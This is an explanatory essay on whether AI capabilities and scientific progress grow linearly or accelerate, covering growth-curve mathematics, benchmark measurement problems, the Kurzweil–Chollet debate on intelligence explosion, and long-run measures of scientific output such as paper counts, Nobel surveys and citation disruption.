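# Is AI progress linear or accelerating? The evidence on science, computing and AI capabilities

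## What it means for progress to be linear or accelerating

Researchers have long disagreed about whether science advances at a steady rate or ever faster, and they now disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, argued that science is not exploding, no matter how many people work on it or how many papers they publish. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, made a related case about AI in September 2026. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found signs of acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. After spending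 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR's best guess was that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to grade.

Many forecasts depend on whether AI progress is steady or speeding up. If it is steady, a sensible guess for the next two years is a repeat of the last two; if it is speeding up, that guess is too low, and the error grows the further ahead one looks. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an improved system helps to build the next one), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. The answer also matters to investors. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the AI boom as a series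 of bets on exponential growth, with trillions of dollars at stake.

Some of the disagreement over whether AI progress is linear or accelerating is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "linear" and "exponential" without saying what they are measuring.

### The shapes of growth

Write $y$ for the quantity someone measures and $t$ for time. Growth is *linear* when $y$ rises by the same amount in each period:

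$$y = a + bt$$

Growth is *exponential* when each period multiplies $y$ by the same factor, so that it doubles at regular intervals. With a doubling time of $d$:

$$y = a \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

"Accelerating" is a looser term than "linear" or "exponential". An exponential curve accelerates in absolute terms, since each period adds more than the one before, while its percentage growth rate stays constant. A quadratic curve, $y = at^2$, also accelerates, but its doubling time lengthens. Axios explains exponential growth as a number that "keeps going up faster", which also describes quadratic growth. Showing that progress is accelerating therefore doesn't show that it is exponential.

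*Superexponential* growth is growth in which the doubling time itself shrinks. One formula for it is the double exponential:

$$y = a \cdot e^{e^{ct}}$$

*Hyperbolic* growth is an extreme case, which reaches infinity at a finite date $t_0$:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted this last curve, which it called a "singularity" model, and seven others to measures of AI capability. The shapes are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data. On any one measure, several of the faster-than-linear curves did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

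An example with small numbers makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the longest task that an AI model can usually complete is one that takes a skilled person 15 minutes, and that later models reach 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Here are two possible timetables:

| Task length | Doublings so far | Steady timetable | Quickening timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | month 0 | month 0 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | month 7 | month 7 |
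| 60 minutes | 2 | month 14 | month 12 |
| 120 minutes | 3 | month 21 | month 15 |

On the steady timetable, the gains are 15, 30 and then 60 minutes, each over seven months, so growth in minutes is exponential. On a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, each doubling is the same step up, so the points lie on a straight line. People who agree on the numbers can therefore call the same record either exponential or linear, depending on which scale they use.

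If task length doubles in seven months, then in five, then in three, its growth rate rises from about 3.3 times a year to 5.3 and then 16. This is superexponential growth, and it curves upward even on a log scale.

METR originally estimated that the time horizon, its measure of task length, doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. But the older set of tasks gave 109 days for that same period, so changing the test can also change the doubling time.

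An example of hyperbolic growth is Rodriguez's illustration of what could happen if Anthropic's speed-up kept climbing. Two years' worth of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Because each interval is half the one before, the total in months (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …) never exceeds 24, so an unlimited number of steps would fit into two years. No physical process can finish such a series. Shortages of chips or electricity, or the time an experiment takes, would stop it first, so a hyperbolic curve can describe at most part of the record.

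Growth can also depart from the exponential in the other direction. A *sigmoid*, or S-curve, has the formula

$$y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-c(t - t_0)}}$$

A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost exactly exponential, runs nearly straight around its midpoint $t_0$, and levels off at $K$. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon data and placed the midpoint in June 2025, but acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true but treats it as an annoying talking point. That criticism seems fair, because the claim applies to every growth process and so doesn't help predict when AI progress will slow.

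### Benchmarks and saturation

Much of the evidence about AI capabilities comes from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. FrontierMath, for example, began as 300 mathematics problems that most people would find very hard. A model's score is usually the fraction of tasks it gets right.

A score of this kind cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%, and it stops being informative well before then. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument with a limited range. Models of different ability all score near zero if every task is too hard, and near the top if every task is too easy. *Saturation* is the point at which models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish them.

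The essay quantifies this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Under the essay's simplified model, a result of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a result of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points. Spreading the tasks over a wider range of difficulty postpones saturation but leaves fewer tasks at each level, which makes the measurement noisier.

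Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Researchers then write harder ones, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so they can't be combined into a long trend line. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

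The limited range also distorts the apparent shape of progress. Suppose that models improve by the same amount each year on some underlying scale, and that benchmark scores follow the usual S-shaped curve as they do. The yearly scores could be about 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first five scores seem to show progress accelerating and the last five seem to show it stalling, even though the underlying rate of improvement is constant.

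### The scale problem

That example assumed an underlying scale with equal steps. The harder problem is that nobody has one.

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that the typical benchmark is a miscellaneous set of tasks, and that its score can roughly rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are. The choice of tasks determines, often unintentionally, how much a given improvement raises the score. If many tasks are about equally difficult, a small improvement at that level raises the score a lot. Lizka imagines a model that suddenly solves 60 more FrontierMath problems. A new training method may have sped up progress in mathematics, or the 60 problems may all have required one skill that the model had lacked. The score would be the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which happened is to look at the problems.

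Even the ranking of models in mathematics can depend on the difficulty of the problems. One model might solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest ones, while another solves 60% and 5%.

The problem is worse for "general capability" because it has no natural unit. If four successive models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale, progress looks linear. Relabeling those values as 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps the models in the same order but makes progress look exponential. If the evidence supports only the order, it supports both descriptions equally.

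A claim of exponential growth is a claim about ratios, which are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. Celsius has no true zero, so although a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The ECI has no true zero either. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, a rise of 15%. Had it chosen 10 and 30, the same improvement would have been a tripling. Whether the ECI itself grows exponentially therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

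### Outside units and changes of slope

One reply is to measure progress in units that mean something outside the test. Lizka is sceptical of grab-bags but more relaxed about three such measures: the length of tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take humans; how much faster people work with AI than without it; and the profits an AI agent earns. Hours and money have true zeros, so doubling has a definite meaning. They also let researchers combine tests that would otherwise be incomparable. METR timed human experts to put one-second tasks and eight-hour tasks on the same axis.

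Measuring tasks by the time a person needs is an improvement because it fixes the unit, but it doesn't settle how much more ability a longer task requires. The time a person needs rises steeply as a problem gets harder for them. A physics student might solve one problem in ten minutes and need three working weeks for another, which is 720 times as long, but few teachers would call it 720 times as hard. If this pattern holds in general, the length of tasks a model can complete could grow exponentially while its ability grows steadily. Human time may still be the better measure for someone who wants to know how much paid work a model could take over, but perhaps not for someone asking how clever it is.

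The other reply is that a change of slope on a fixed scale is informative even when the slope itself is not. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the ECI, on which a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI reports that the best scores have risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held throughout, 6 points a year would mean a doubling of task length every ten months, and 14 points a doubling about every four. The speed-up appears on both measures, as a steeper straight line on the index and as faster exponential growth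 in task length.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Let $f$ be any smooth restretching of the scale that keeps the models in order. The slope of the redrawn curve is

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(y) = f'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}$$

At a sudden break in the trend, $f'(y)$ has the same value just before and just after, so if the slope doubles there on one scale, it doubles on all of them. A sharp break is therefore much better evidence than the overall shape of a long, smooth curve, which we can change freely by rescaling.

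In practice the argument is weaker than the algebra suggests. New models come out weeks or months apart, so analysts have to estimate each slope over a year or more. The two periods then cover different parts of the scale, where a one-point gain may represent a different amount of progress. The argument also assumes that the scale is restretched smoothly. If a batch of new benchmarks enters an index around the date of the break and separates the newest models more finely, the scale itself changes there, which could produce the change of slope. Lizka gives a reason to expect this, which is that people look for new tests when existing ones cannot separate similar models. Agreement between benchmarks does not rule this out, since 20 that show the same trend might amount to about three independent data points. A measured change of slope deserves to be taken seriously, but it needs checking against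 a scale built some other way.

### Inputs, capabilities and effects

"Progress" commonly refers to three different things, and a well-chosen scale does not help if two people are measuring different ones. *Inputs* are what goes into research, such as researchers, money and computing power. *Capabilities* are what the resulting AI models can do. *Effects* are the resulting changes in science or the economy. The bets that Axios describes involve all three, because the industry expects acceleration in the technology, in demand for it, and in the supply of chips, power and data.

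These can have different shapes at the same time. Suppose capability $C$ grows with the logarithm of resources $R$, so that each further step takes a multiplication of spending, and suppose resources grow exponentially:

$$C = k \ln R, \qquad R = R_0 e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = k \ln R_0 + kgt$$

Capability then grows linearly while spending grows exponentially, and it stops growing as soon as spending does. Rising capability can therefore hide the rising cost of each improvement. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated and that each unit of it has cost more than the last.

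People arguing about scientific progress have long confused inputs with results. The number of published papers has grown enormously, but Chollet treats it as an indicator of the resources science consumes rather than of its progress.

Inferring effects from capabilities is just as unreliable. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that many companies now have AI write nearly all of their software code and ship moderately faster, but it remains unclear whether users are better off. He also describes a "production-progress paradox" in research, in which individual scientists become more productive while science as a whole slows down by most measures. If he is right, faster improvement in AI models' capabilities is weak evidence that science has sped up. Slow-moving economic statistics are equally weak evidence that the models have stalled, because effects arrive late. Most people ultimately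 care about the effects, but in Narayanan's view true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

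## Chollet's argument that science progresses linearly, and the replies

### Kurzweil's law and its milestones

Chollet was answering Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the rate of technological progress itself increases, because each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next and success attracts more money and people. He argued that any one method eventually reaches its limits (he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019), but another then replaces it. He thought most forecasters miss this acceleration because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, and they extend it as a straight line.

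Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. It assumes that the rate doubles every decade. Kurzweil seems to have applied the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. He expected a century's worth of progress in 25 years, which is the total for ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is only 67 years' worth over the first 25 years and about 15,000 over the century. A more serious problem is that a "year of progress" has no definition.

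Kurzweil did have one good set of measurements. He plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. That is superexponential growth, measured in a unit with a true zero. But the data cover only one unusual technology, and Kurzweil meant his law to apply to technology in general and to biological evolution.

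Kurzweil (2005) relied on a chart of milestones to support the wider law. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he listed turning points from the origin of life onwards and plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. With log scales on both axes, the points fall roughly on a straight line that runs down towards the present.

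The choice of milestones affects the shape of the line, an objection the computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) redraws the chart as someone might have drawn it in 1906, with the printing press 450 years back, then the steam engine, the railroad, the telegraph, the telephone, and radio 12 years back. That line points to a singularity in about 1945. Kurzweil also counts the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event, and splitting them into three would break the pattern.

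A blogger worked out why such charts come out straight in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006). People who summarize a very long history tend to pick a few events from recent decades, a few from recent centuries, a few from recent millennia and so on. Suppose that their picks are evenly spaced on a log timeline, so that each event lies $r$ times as far back as the one that followed it. Counting backwards from the present, with event $i$ happening $t_i$ years ago:

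$$t_{i+1} = r\,t_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_{i+1} - t_i = (r-1)\,t_i$$

The gap between events is proportional to $t$, the time before the present, which produces Kurzweil's straight line. Events 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago have gaps of 90, 900 and 9,000 years, whatever else happened in between. The pattern is also hyperbolic, because events crowd together without limit as $t$ approaches zero, and $t$ is zero when the chart is drawn. Taken literally, the method would have put a singularity in the present for a list-maker in any century. Kevin Drum illustrated the absurdity in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) by extending Kurzweil's chart, which stopped about 30 years short of the present. The extended chart implied that paradigm-busting inventions should have been arriving about once a week.

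Kurzweil replied to Drum that the chart showed a general trend in the past and was not a model for extrapolation. He also argued that the line doesn't depend on his own choices, since fifteen lists from other sources produce it too. But pooling lists removes only the quirks of individual list-makers. They all know more about recent centuries than about distant ones, and pooling can't correct for that shared bias. The general direction is surely right, since engineers do work faster than evolution, but the chart can't show how much faster, or whether inventors have sped up since 1900.

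Kurzweil's cleanest version of the chart uses 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis distilled from these lists. Modis strongly disagreed with Kurzweil about exponential trends. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford University, he gave many examples of growth that looked exponential at first and turned out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil's theory allows for S-curves, as long as a new one always starts when the old one flattens.

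### Chollet's case

Chollet took the opposite view in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He returned to it in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, and later in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. An intelligence explosion is the very sharp acceleration that recursive self-improvement might cause.

Chollet starts from the premise that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists made computers and the internet possible, and now use both to do more science. He argues that we can therefore look at the record of science to see where self-improvement leads, instead of speculating about machines.

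Chollet argues that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the resources behind it have grown exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew roughly tenfold every 50 years, or doubled every 15. Computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less, and that most of the leading algorithms of 2012 dated from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2017 he added that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920 and that medicine had progressed linearly for decades by nearly every measure.

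Chollet explains the gap partly by arguing that the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries. He says no information theorist will ever match the 1948 paper that founded the subject. He attributes the rest of the gap to friction. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger communities spend more time keeping up with one another, and the remaining experiments need costlier equipment. Chollet compares science to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it moves. Air resistance keeps the device from reaching infinite speed, and without air some other limit would.

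In the same interview he gave a different explanation, that the research community expects linear progress and adjusts its spending to get it. If investment falls, easy discoveries accumulate until someone steps in to make them. If he is right, progress is linear partly because of how societies fund research, and companies competing to build better AI might behave differently.

Chollet's last step is to apply the pattern to AI. He imagines a program that builds each discovery about AI into its own code. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is worth less than the one before, and in his model the second effect is stronger. Progress falls towards zero unless the program gets exponentially more computing power, in which case progress can be linear. He grants that it could look exponential at the start if enough big discoveries remain. This is a large concession, because nobody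 knows how many remain, and ten years of exponential progress would be enough for most of his opponents' arguments to hold.

### His model of discovery

To support the claim that discoveries get harder, Chollet ran a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the discoveries that give them the most total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact declines exponentially.

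Those three numbers don't fit an exponential decline, which would need a constant ratio between successive researchers. A different rule fits better, and it follows from the set-up. Researchers take the discoveries with the best ratio of impact to effort. If they have taken everything with a ratio above $q$, their total effort $E$ and total impact $I$ are, on average,

$$E = \frac{10^4}{6q^2}, \qquad I = \frac{10^4}{3q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \approx 82\sqrt{E}$$

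| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Exponential decline from the first two | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 801 | 816 |
| Second | 310 | 310 | 338 |
| Third | 246 | 120 | 259 |

Under the square-root rule, four times the effort yields twice the total impact, so exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing progress, at half the growth rate. This holds for about the first 17 researchers, who together achieve two-thirds of the available impact. After that, returns dwindle to nothing. In this model, exponential effort therefore produces exponential growth and then a halt, not the lasting linear progress Chollet argues for.

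Chollet's verbal argument works better than his simulation. He says each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next by some factor. If that factor is $f$ and resources grow at a constant rate $g$, discoveries arrive every $\ln f / g$ years, which is linear progress. But the pace depends on $g$. By his own figures, the number of scientists grew more than three times as fast in the twentieth century as before it, so the pace of discovery should also have more than tripled, a considerable one-time acceleration.

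### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, answered the 2017 essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, because some part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky refuted this universal claim with the counterexample of world GDP, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks because people either expanded the scarce input or found a way around it.

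Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science's recent progress had been linear, but he blamed human institutions and human brains, and expected neither to limit an AI system. Scientists can exchange ideas only as fast as they can talk and read, and each new scientist has to start learning from scratch, whereas software can be copied whole. So he and Chollet disagree more about whether AI would share these limits than about the history of science.

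Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game over centuries. It shows that a machine can do without accumulated human knowledge. However, a computer can simulate Go perfectly and score it automatically, so AlphaGo Zero could run a huge number of experiments quickly. Experiments in biology take longer because researchers often have to wait for cells to grow.

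He also guessed at how much friction there would be. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, he suggested, the field might move only 50 times faster, and computers 1,000 times as fast might speed it up by at most a factor of 5. By these guesses, friction would remove 95% or more of the improvement, but the remaining speedup would still be very large. Chollet's argument shows that such losses would occur but gives no way to estimate their size.

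Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, rejected the linear reading of history. He cited the growth of world population and of GDP per person, and argued that the supply of capable brains limits progress, at least at the frontier. He argued that AI would remove that limit because its owners could run a million copies of a good system, which is impossible with a good scientist. He also argued that large numbers of people work together poorly, citing an online experiment in which 1.2 million players took 394 hours to finish a Pokémon game that one child can finish in about 25. The experiment supports Chollet's point about the difficulty of coordination, but Crivello uses it to suggest that an AI system could do better than a crowd. Nobody yet knows whether a million AI systems doing research would coordinate any better than a million people.

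Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but thought that scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use the results of past research to make further progress. His examples were computer simulations that help physicists and quantum physics that helps engineers build computers. Chollet accepts that such feedback exists but claims that rising difficulty cancels it out. Examples of feedback can't show whether he is right.

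A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied to Chollet's claim that computers were only incrementally more useful in 2017 than in 2012, 2002 or 1992, despite exponential growth in transistors and programmers. The commenter suggested that exponential improvement feels incremental to the people experiencing it. Under Weber's law, a rule of thumb from psychology, people perceive the strength of a stimulus on a roughly logarithmic scale, so each doubling of performance feels like the same step up. The millionfold gain in computer speed that Chollet mentions is about 20 doublings, which a user might experience as 20 equal steps. People also benefit less from each extra unit of anything they already have plenty of, which also makes exponential gains feel smaller.

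Chollet could still be right about usefulness despite this reply. If progress means what people get out of science, and they get 20 equal steps, then progress was linear. But the reply weakens his inference about AI, because an intelligence explosion depends on an AI system's performance. A system that doubles its performance every year does so whether or not its users are impressed.

Some observers still expect roughly what Chollet did. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Unlike Chollet's analogy with science, this forecast concerns a process that people can now measure directly.

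### The missing data

Chollet documented the growth in resources, but he never measured the output. In 2012 he said he had given his simulated discoveries random values because he had no data. He left collecting data to others and told readers to treat his model as something from a random blog. Five years later he wrote that scientific progress was "measurably linear" and referred readers to the 2012 essay, which contains no such measurement. The critic on LessWrong called his claim about the usefulness of computers subjective and unjustified, and the same is true of his claims about physics and mathematics.

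He later added a note to the 2012 essay, saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who surveyed scientists about the importance of past discoveries, now supplied the data. In the podcast interview he relied on their survey and described the quantity that he thinks people should measure, the "temporal density of significance". Experts rate the significance $s_i$ of each major discovery, and one adds up the ratings for each period of length $\Delta$:

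$$D(t) = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_{i\,\in\,[t,\;t+\Delta]} s_i$$

If $D$ is flat, total progress follows a straight line. If progress is exponential, $D$ should rise exponentially too, because discoveries come more often or each one matters more. Chollet said the graph is flat in every discipline. He also called his wider conclusion an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

The definition is sensible, and it keeps results separate from resources, which counts of papers and patents do not. Using it properly is much harder. The ratings have to be numbers that one can add, so that a discovery rated 8 is worth two rated 4. If experts rate on a compressed scale, as Weber's law suggests they might, exponential growth in significance would come out looking linear. The list must also include every important discovery. A panel that rates a fixed number of discoveries per decade will miss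 any growth in how many there are. And recent work has had less time to prove its worth, which would make the present look slow. (Kurzweil's chart has the opposite bias.)

Another difficulty is that Chollet's impressions are mostly of progress within a field. If every field advanced linearly but the number of fields doubled every 30 years, science as a whole would advance exponentially. Chollet anticipated this objection and replied that new fields also become harder to find, but he supported this reply with the same model of discovery.

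Impressions still have some value as evidence. If the output of physics had grown in step with the number of scientists, each half-century would have produced about ten times as much as the one before, and physicists would probably have noticed. If output had grown by 1% a year, each half-century would have produced about 1.6 times as much, and probably no one could distinguish that from no growth by comparing quantum mechanics with the transistor. So Chollet's impressions support the claim that results have lagged far behind resources, which is important in itself, but they don't show whether progress has been linear or slowly exponential.

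Kurzweil and the other critics do little better by this standard. Kurzweil's milestones fail because of how people select them, and his computing data have a proper unit but cover a single technology. *A Cute Gimmick* suggests at one point that a major invention has arrived every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution, which is a linear claim with no more data behind it than Chollet's. Crivello supplements his economic figures with Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year and puts the industrial revolution in the last second. The calendar is another list of milestones, one of the fifteen that Kurzweil used.

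World GDP is the critics' best evidence, since it has a unit and a true zero. But it measures the size of the economy, so it grows when there are more workers and machines even if nobody discovers anything. By Chollet's test, it is partly a measure of resources. GDP per person removes the effect of population but still mixes new knowledge with investment and schooling. Past acceleration also may not continue. Vinding (2020) accepts in *When Machines Improve Machines* that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly in the past, but thinks recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware give some reason to doubt another such rise.

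### Chollet's statements in 2025 and 2026

Chollet left Google and in early 2025 launched the AI laboratory Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. It combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which software writes programs to solve problems. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Chollet saw a small but real chance of creating AI that learns as efficiently as people and keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight". In its mission statement, Ndea says that faster scientific progress depends on one factor, AI capable of independent invention.

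This seems to conflict with the argument that removing one bottleneck only exposes the next. Chollet can fairly say that he always thought people could speed up problem-solving, and a launch announcement isn't a forecast. But in 2017 he wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and Ndea's plan makes most sense if inventive minds are scarce.

In 2026, Chollet has commented more on what AI models lack than on how fast they are improving. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, published in March, he argued that models rely on memorized patterns and are poor at combining them to handle something new. His ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this with small video games that come without instructions. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that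 even the top models scored below 1% when it was released, and that any rapid rise would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. But a rapid rise in scores on any benchmark wouldn't by itself show that progress had accelerated.

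## Long-run measurements of scientific output

Chollet did not measure scientific output himself, but several other researchers have tracked it over decades or centuries. Science has no natural unit of output, so each had to choose a proxy, whether papers, prizes, citations or economic productivity. Their results differ largely because they used different proxies.

### Counting papers

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, pioneered counting scientific publications in the mid-twentieth century. He concluded that their number was growing exponentially, but argued in 1963 that growth would level off in an S-curve because a society has limited people and money for research.

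Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested both ideas on publication counts from four databases, covering the seventeenth century to 2018. Only one of the databases reaches back before 1800, so they had to estimate the early figures for the others. A single exponential curve gave growth of 4.10% a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years and multiplies it about a millionfold over the whole period. For the literature as a whole, this curve fitted better than an S-curve. In the physical and technical sciences the S-curve had a slight edge, but a chain of exponential pieces with different growth rates fitted far better than either. For all publications, the pieces were:

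| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| Since 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The doubling time of scientific output has fallen, risen and fallen again, so growth has been roughly exponential, not superexponential. Growth was fastest in the nineteenth century. Bornmann and colleagues link the changes to industrialization, depressions and wars, but they didn't test those explanations.

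These rates describe the cumulative number of papers, which can never fall and responds slowly to changes in yearly output. If yearly output had stopped growing in 2018, the total would still have doubled in about 21 years.

A bigger problem is that paper counts seem to measure effort more than progress. Fanelli and Larivière, cited by Bornmann and colleagues, studied more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found that individual scientists were publishing no more than their predecessors, and in most cases less. The growth in papers therefore comes mainly from growth in the number of scientists. The two growth rates are also similar. Chollet had the number of scientists doubling every 15 years in the twentieth century, and papers have doubled every 14 years since 1952.

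Scientists also need publications for their careers, which encourages them to split one result into several papers and inflates publication counts. In wartime, the counts understate scientific work instead. Publications slowed during the Second World War, when many scientists were working hard on secret projects.

### Comparing discoveries that won Nobel Prizes

Collison, an entrepreneur, and Nielsen, a physicist, whose survey Chollet relied on, tried to measure importance directly. For their article in The Atlantic, they showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and asked which was more important. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* explains that a physicist might, for example, compare giant magnetoresistance, which won the prize in 2007, with the Compton effect, which won in 1927. The sample question that Nanopolitan (2018) quotes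 asks about contributions to scientific understanding, so the survey wasn't primarily about usefulness. For each decade, Collison and Nielsen estimated the probability that scientists would judge a discovery from that decade more important than one from another.

The results varied by field. According to *Science is getting harder*, physicists gave the highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, and broadly lower ratings to the decades since. Chemists and life scientists preferred the second half of the twentieth century to the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. Chollet therefore overstated the result when he said the graph was flat in every discipline.

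Comparing pairs of discoveries is easier than scoring each one out of ten, and it doesn't require inventing a scale. But it produces only a ranking, which, as with AI models, is equally consistent with linear and exponential growth. The survey can therefore show whether typical prizewinning work has become more or less important, but not how quickly.

Hindsight favors older discoveries, but this can't fully explain the physics result. A general preference for old work should also have pulled down the later decades in chemistry and medicine, but in those fields the later decades came out ahead. Physicists may still favor older work more than other scientists do, because their training starts from the quantum mechanics of the 1920s.

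Limiting the survey to prizewinners causes more problems. Nobel committees award about one prize per field per year, so the survey misses any growth in the number of good discoveries. It also leaves out fields without a Nobel Prize, such as computer science. But today's winners come from a much larger pool of research. If the quality of that pool had stayed the same as it grew, the best few discoveries in it should have become more impressive. A flat rating for the winners is therefore some evidence that important discoveries have become harder to make, which is how Clancy interprets the results for chemistry and medicine.

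The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because committees had honoured too little later work to give a good estimate, Collison and Nielsen explain in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They thought this shortage was itself suggestive. Clancy adds that before the 1970s about 90% of awards went to work from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was closer to 50%.

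UnHerd offers two explanations for the growing delay between discoveries and prizes: science may be slowing down, or committees may be waiting longer to see which results last. The delay would also grow if scientists made prizeworthy discoveries faster than committees could reward them. It is therefore weak evidence for a slowdown.

### Measuring disruption through citations

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations to look for work that changes the direction of a field. Their data covered 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Analysis of millions of papers and patents suggests science is becoming less disruptive*. They reasoned that researchers who cite a disruptive paper stop citing the work it built on, but cite both if the paper merely extends earlier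 work.

The CD index turns this into a number. For a given paper, take all the papers that appear in the next five years and cite either it or its references. Let $F$ be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $B$ the number that cite both, and $R$ the number that cite only its references. Then

$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper with $F = 12$, $B = 4$ and $R = 24$ scores 8/40, or 0.2.

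Park and colleagues found that average disruptiveness fell across six decades. The decline occurred in all major fields, according to the University of Arizona's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive* (2023).

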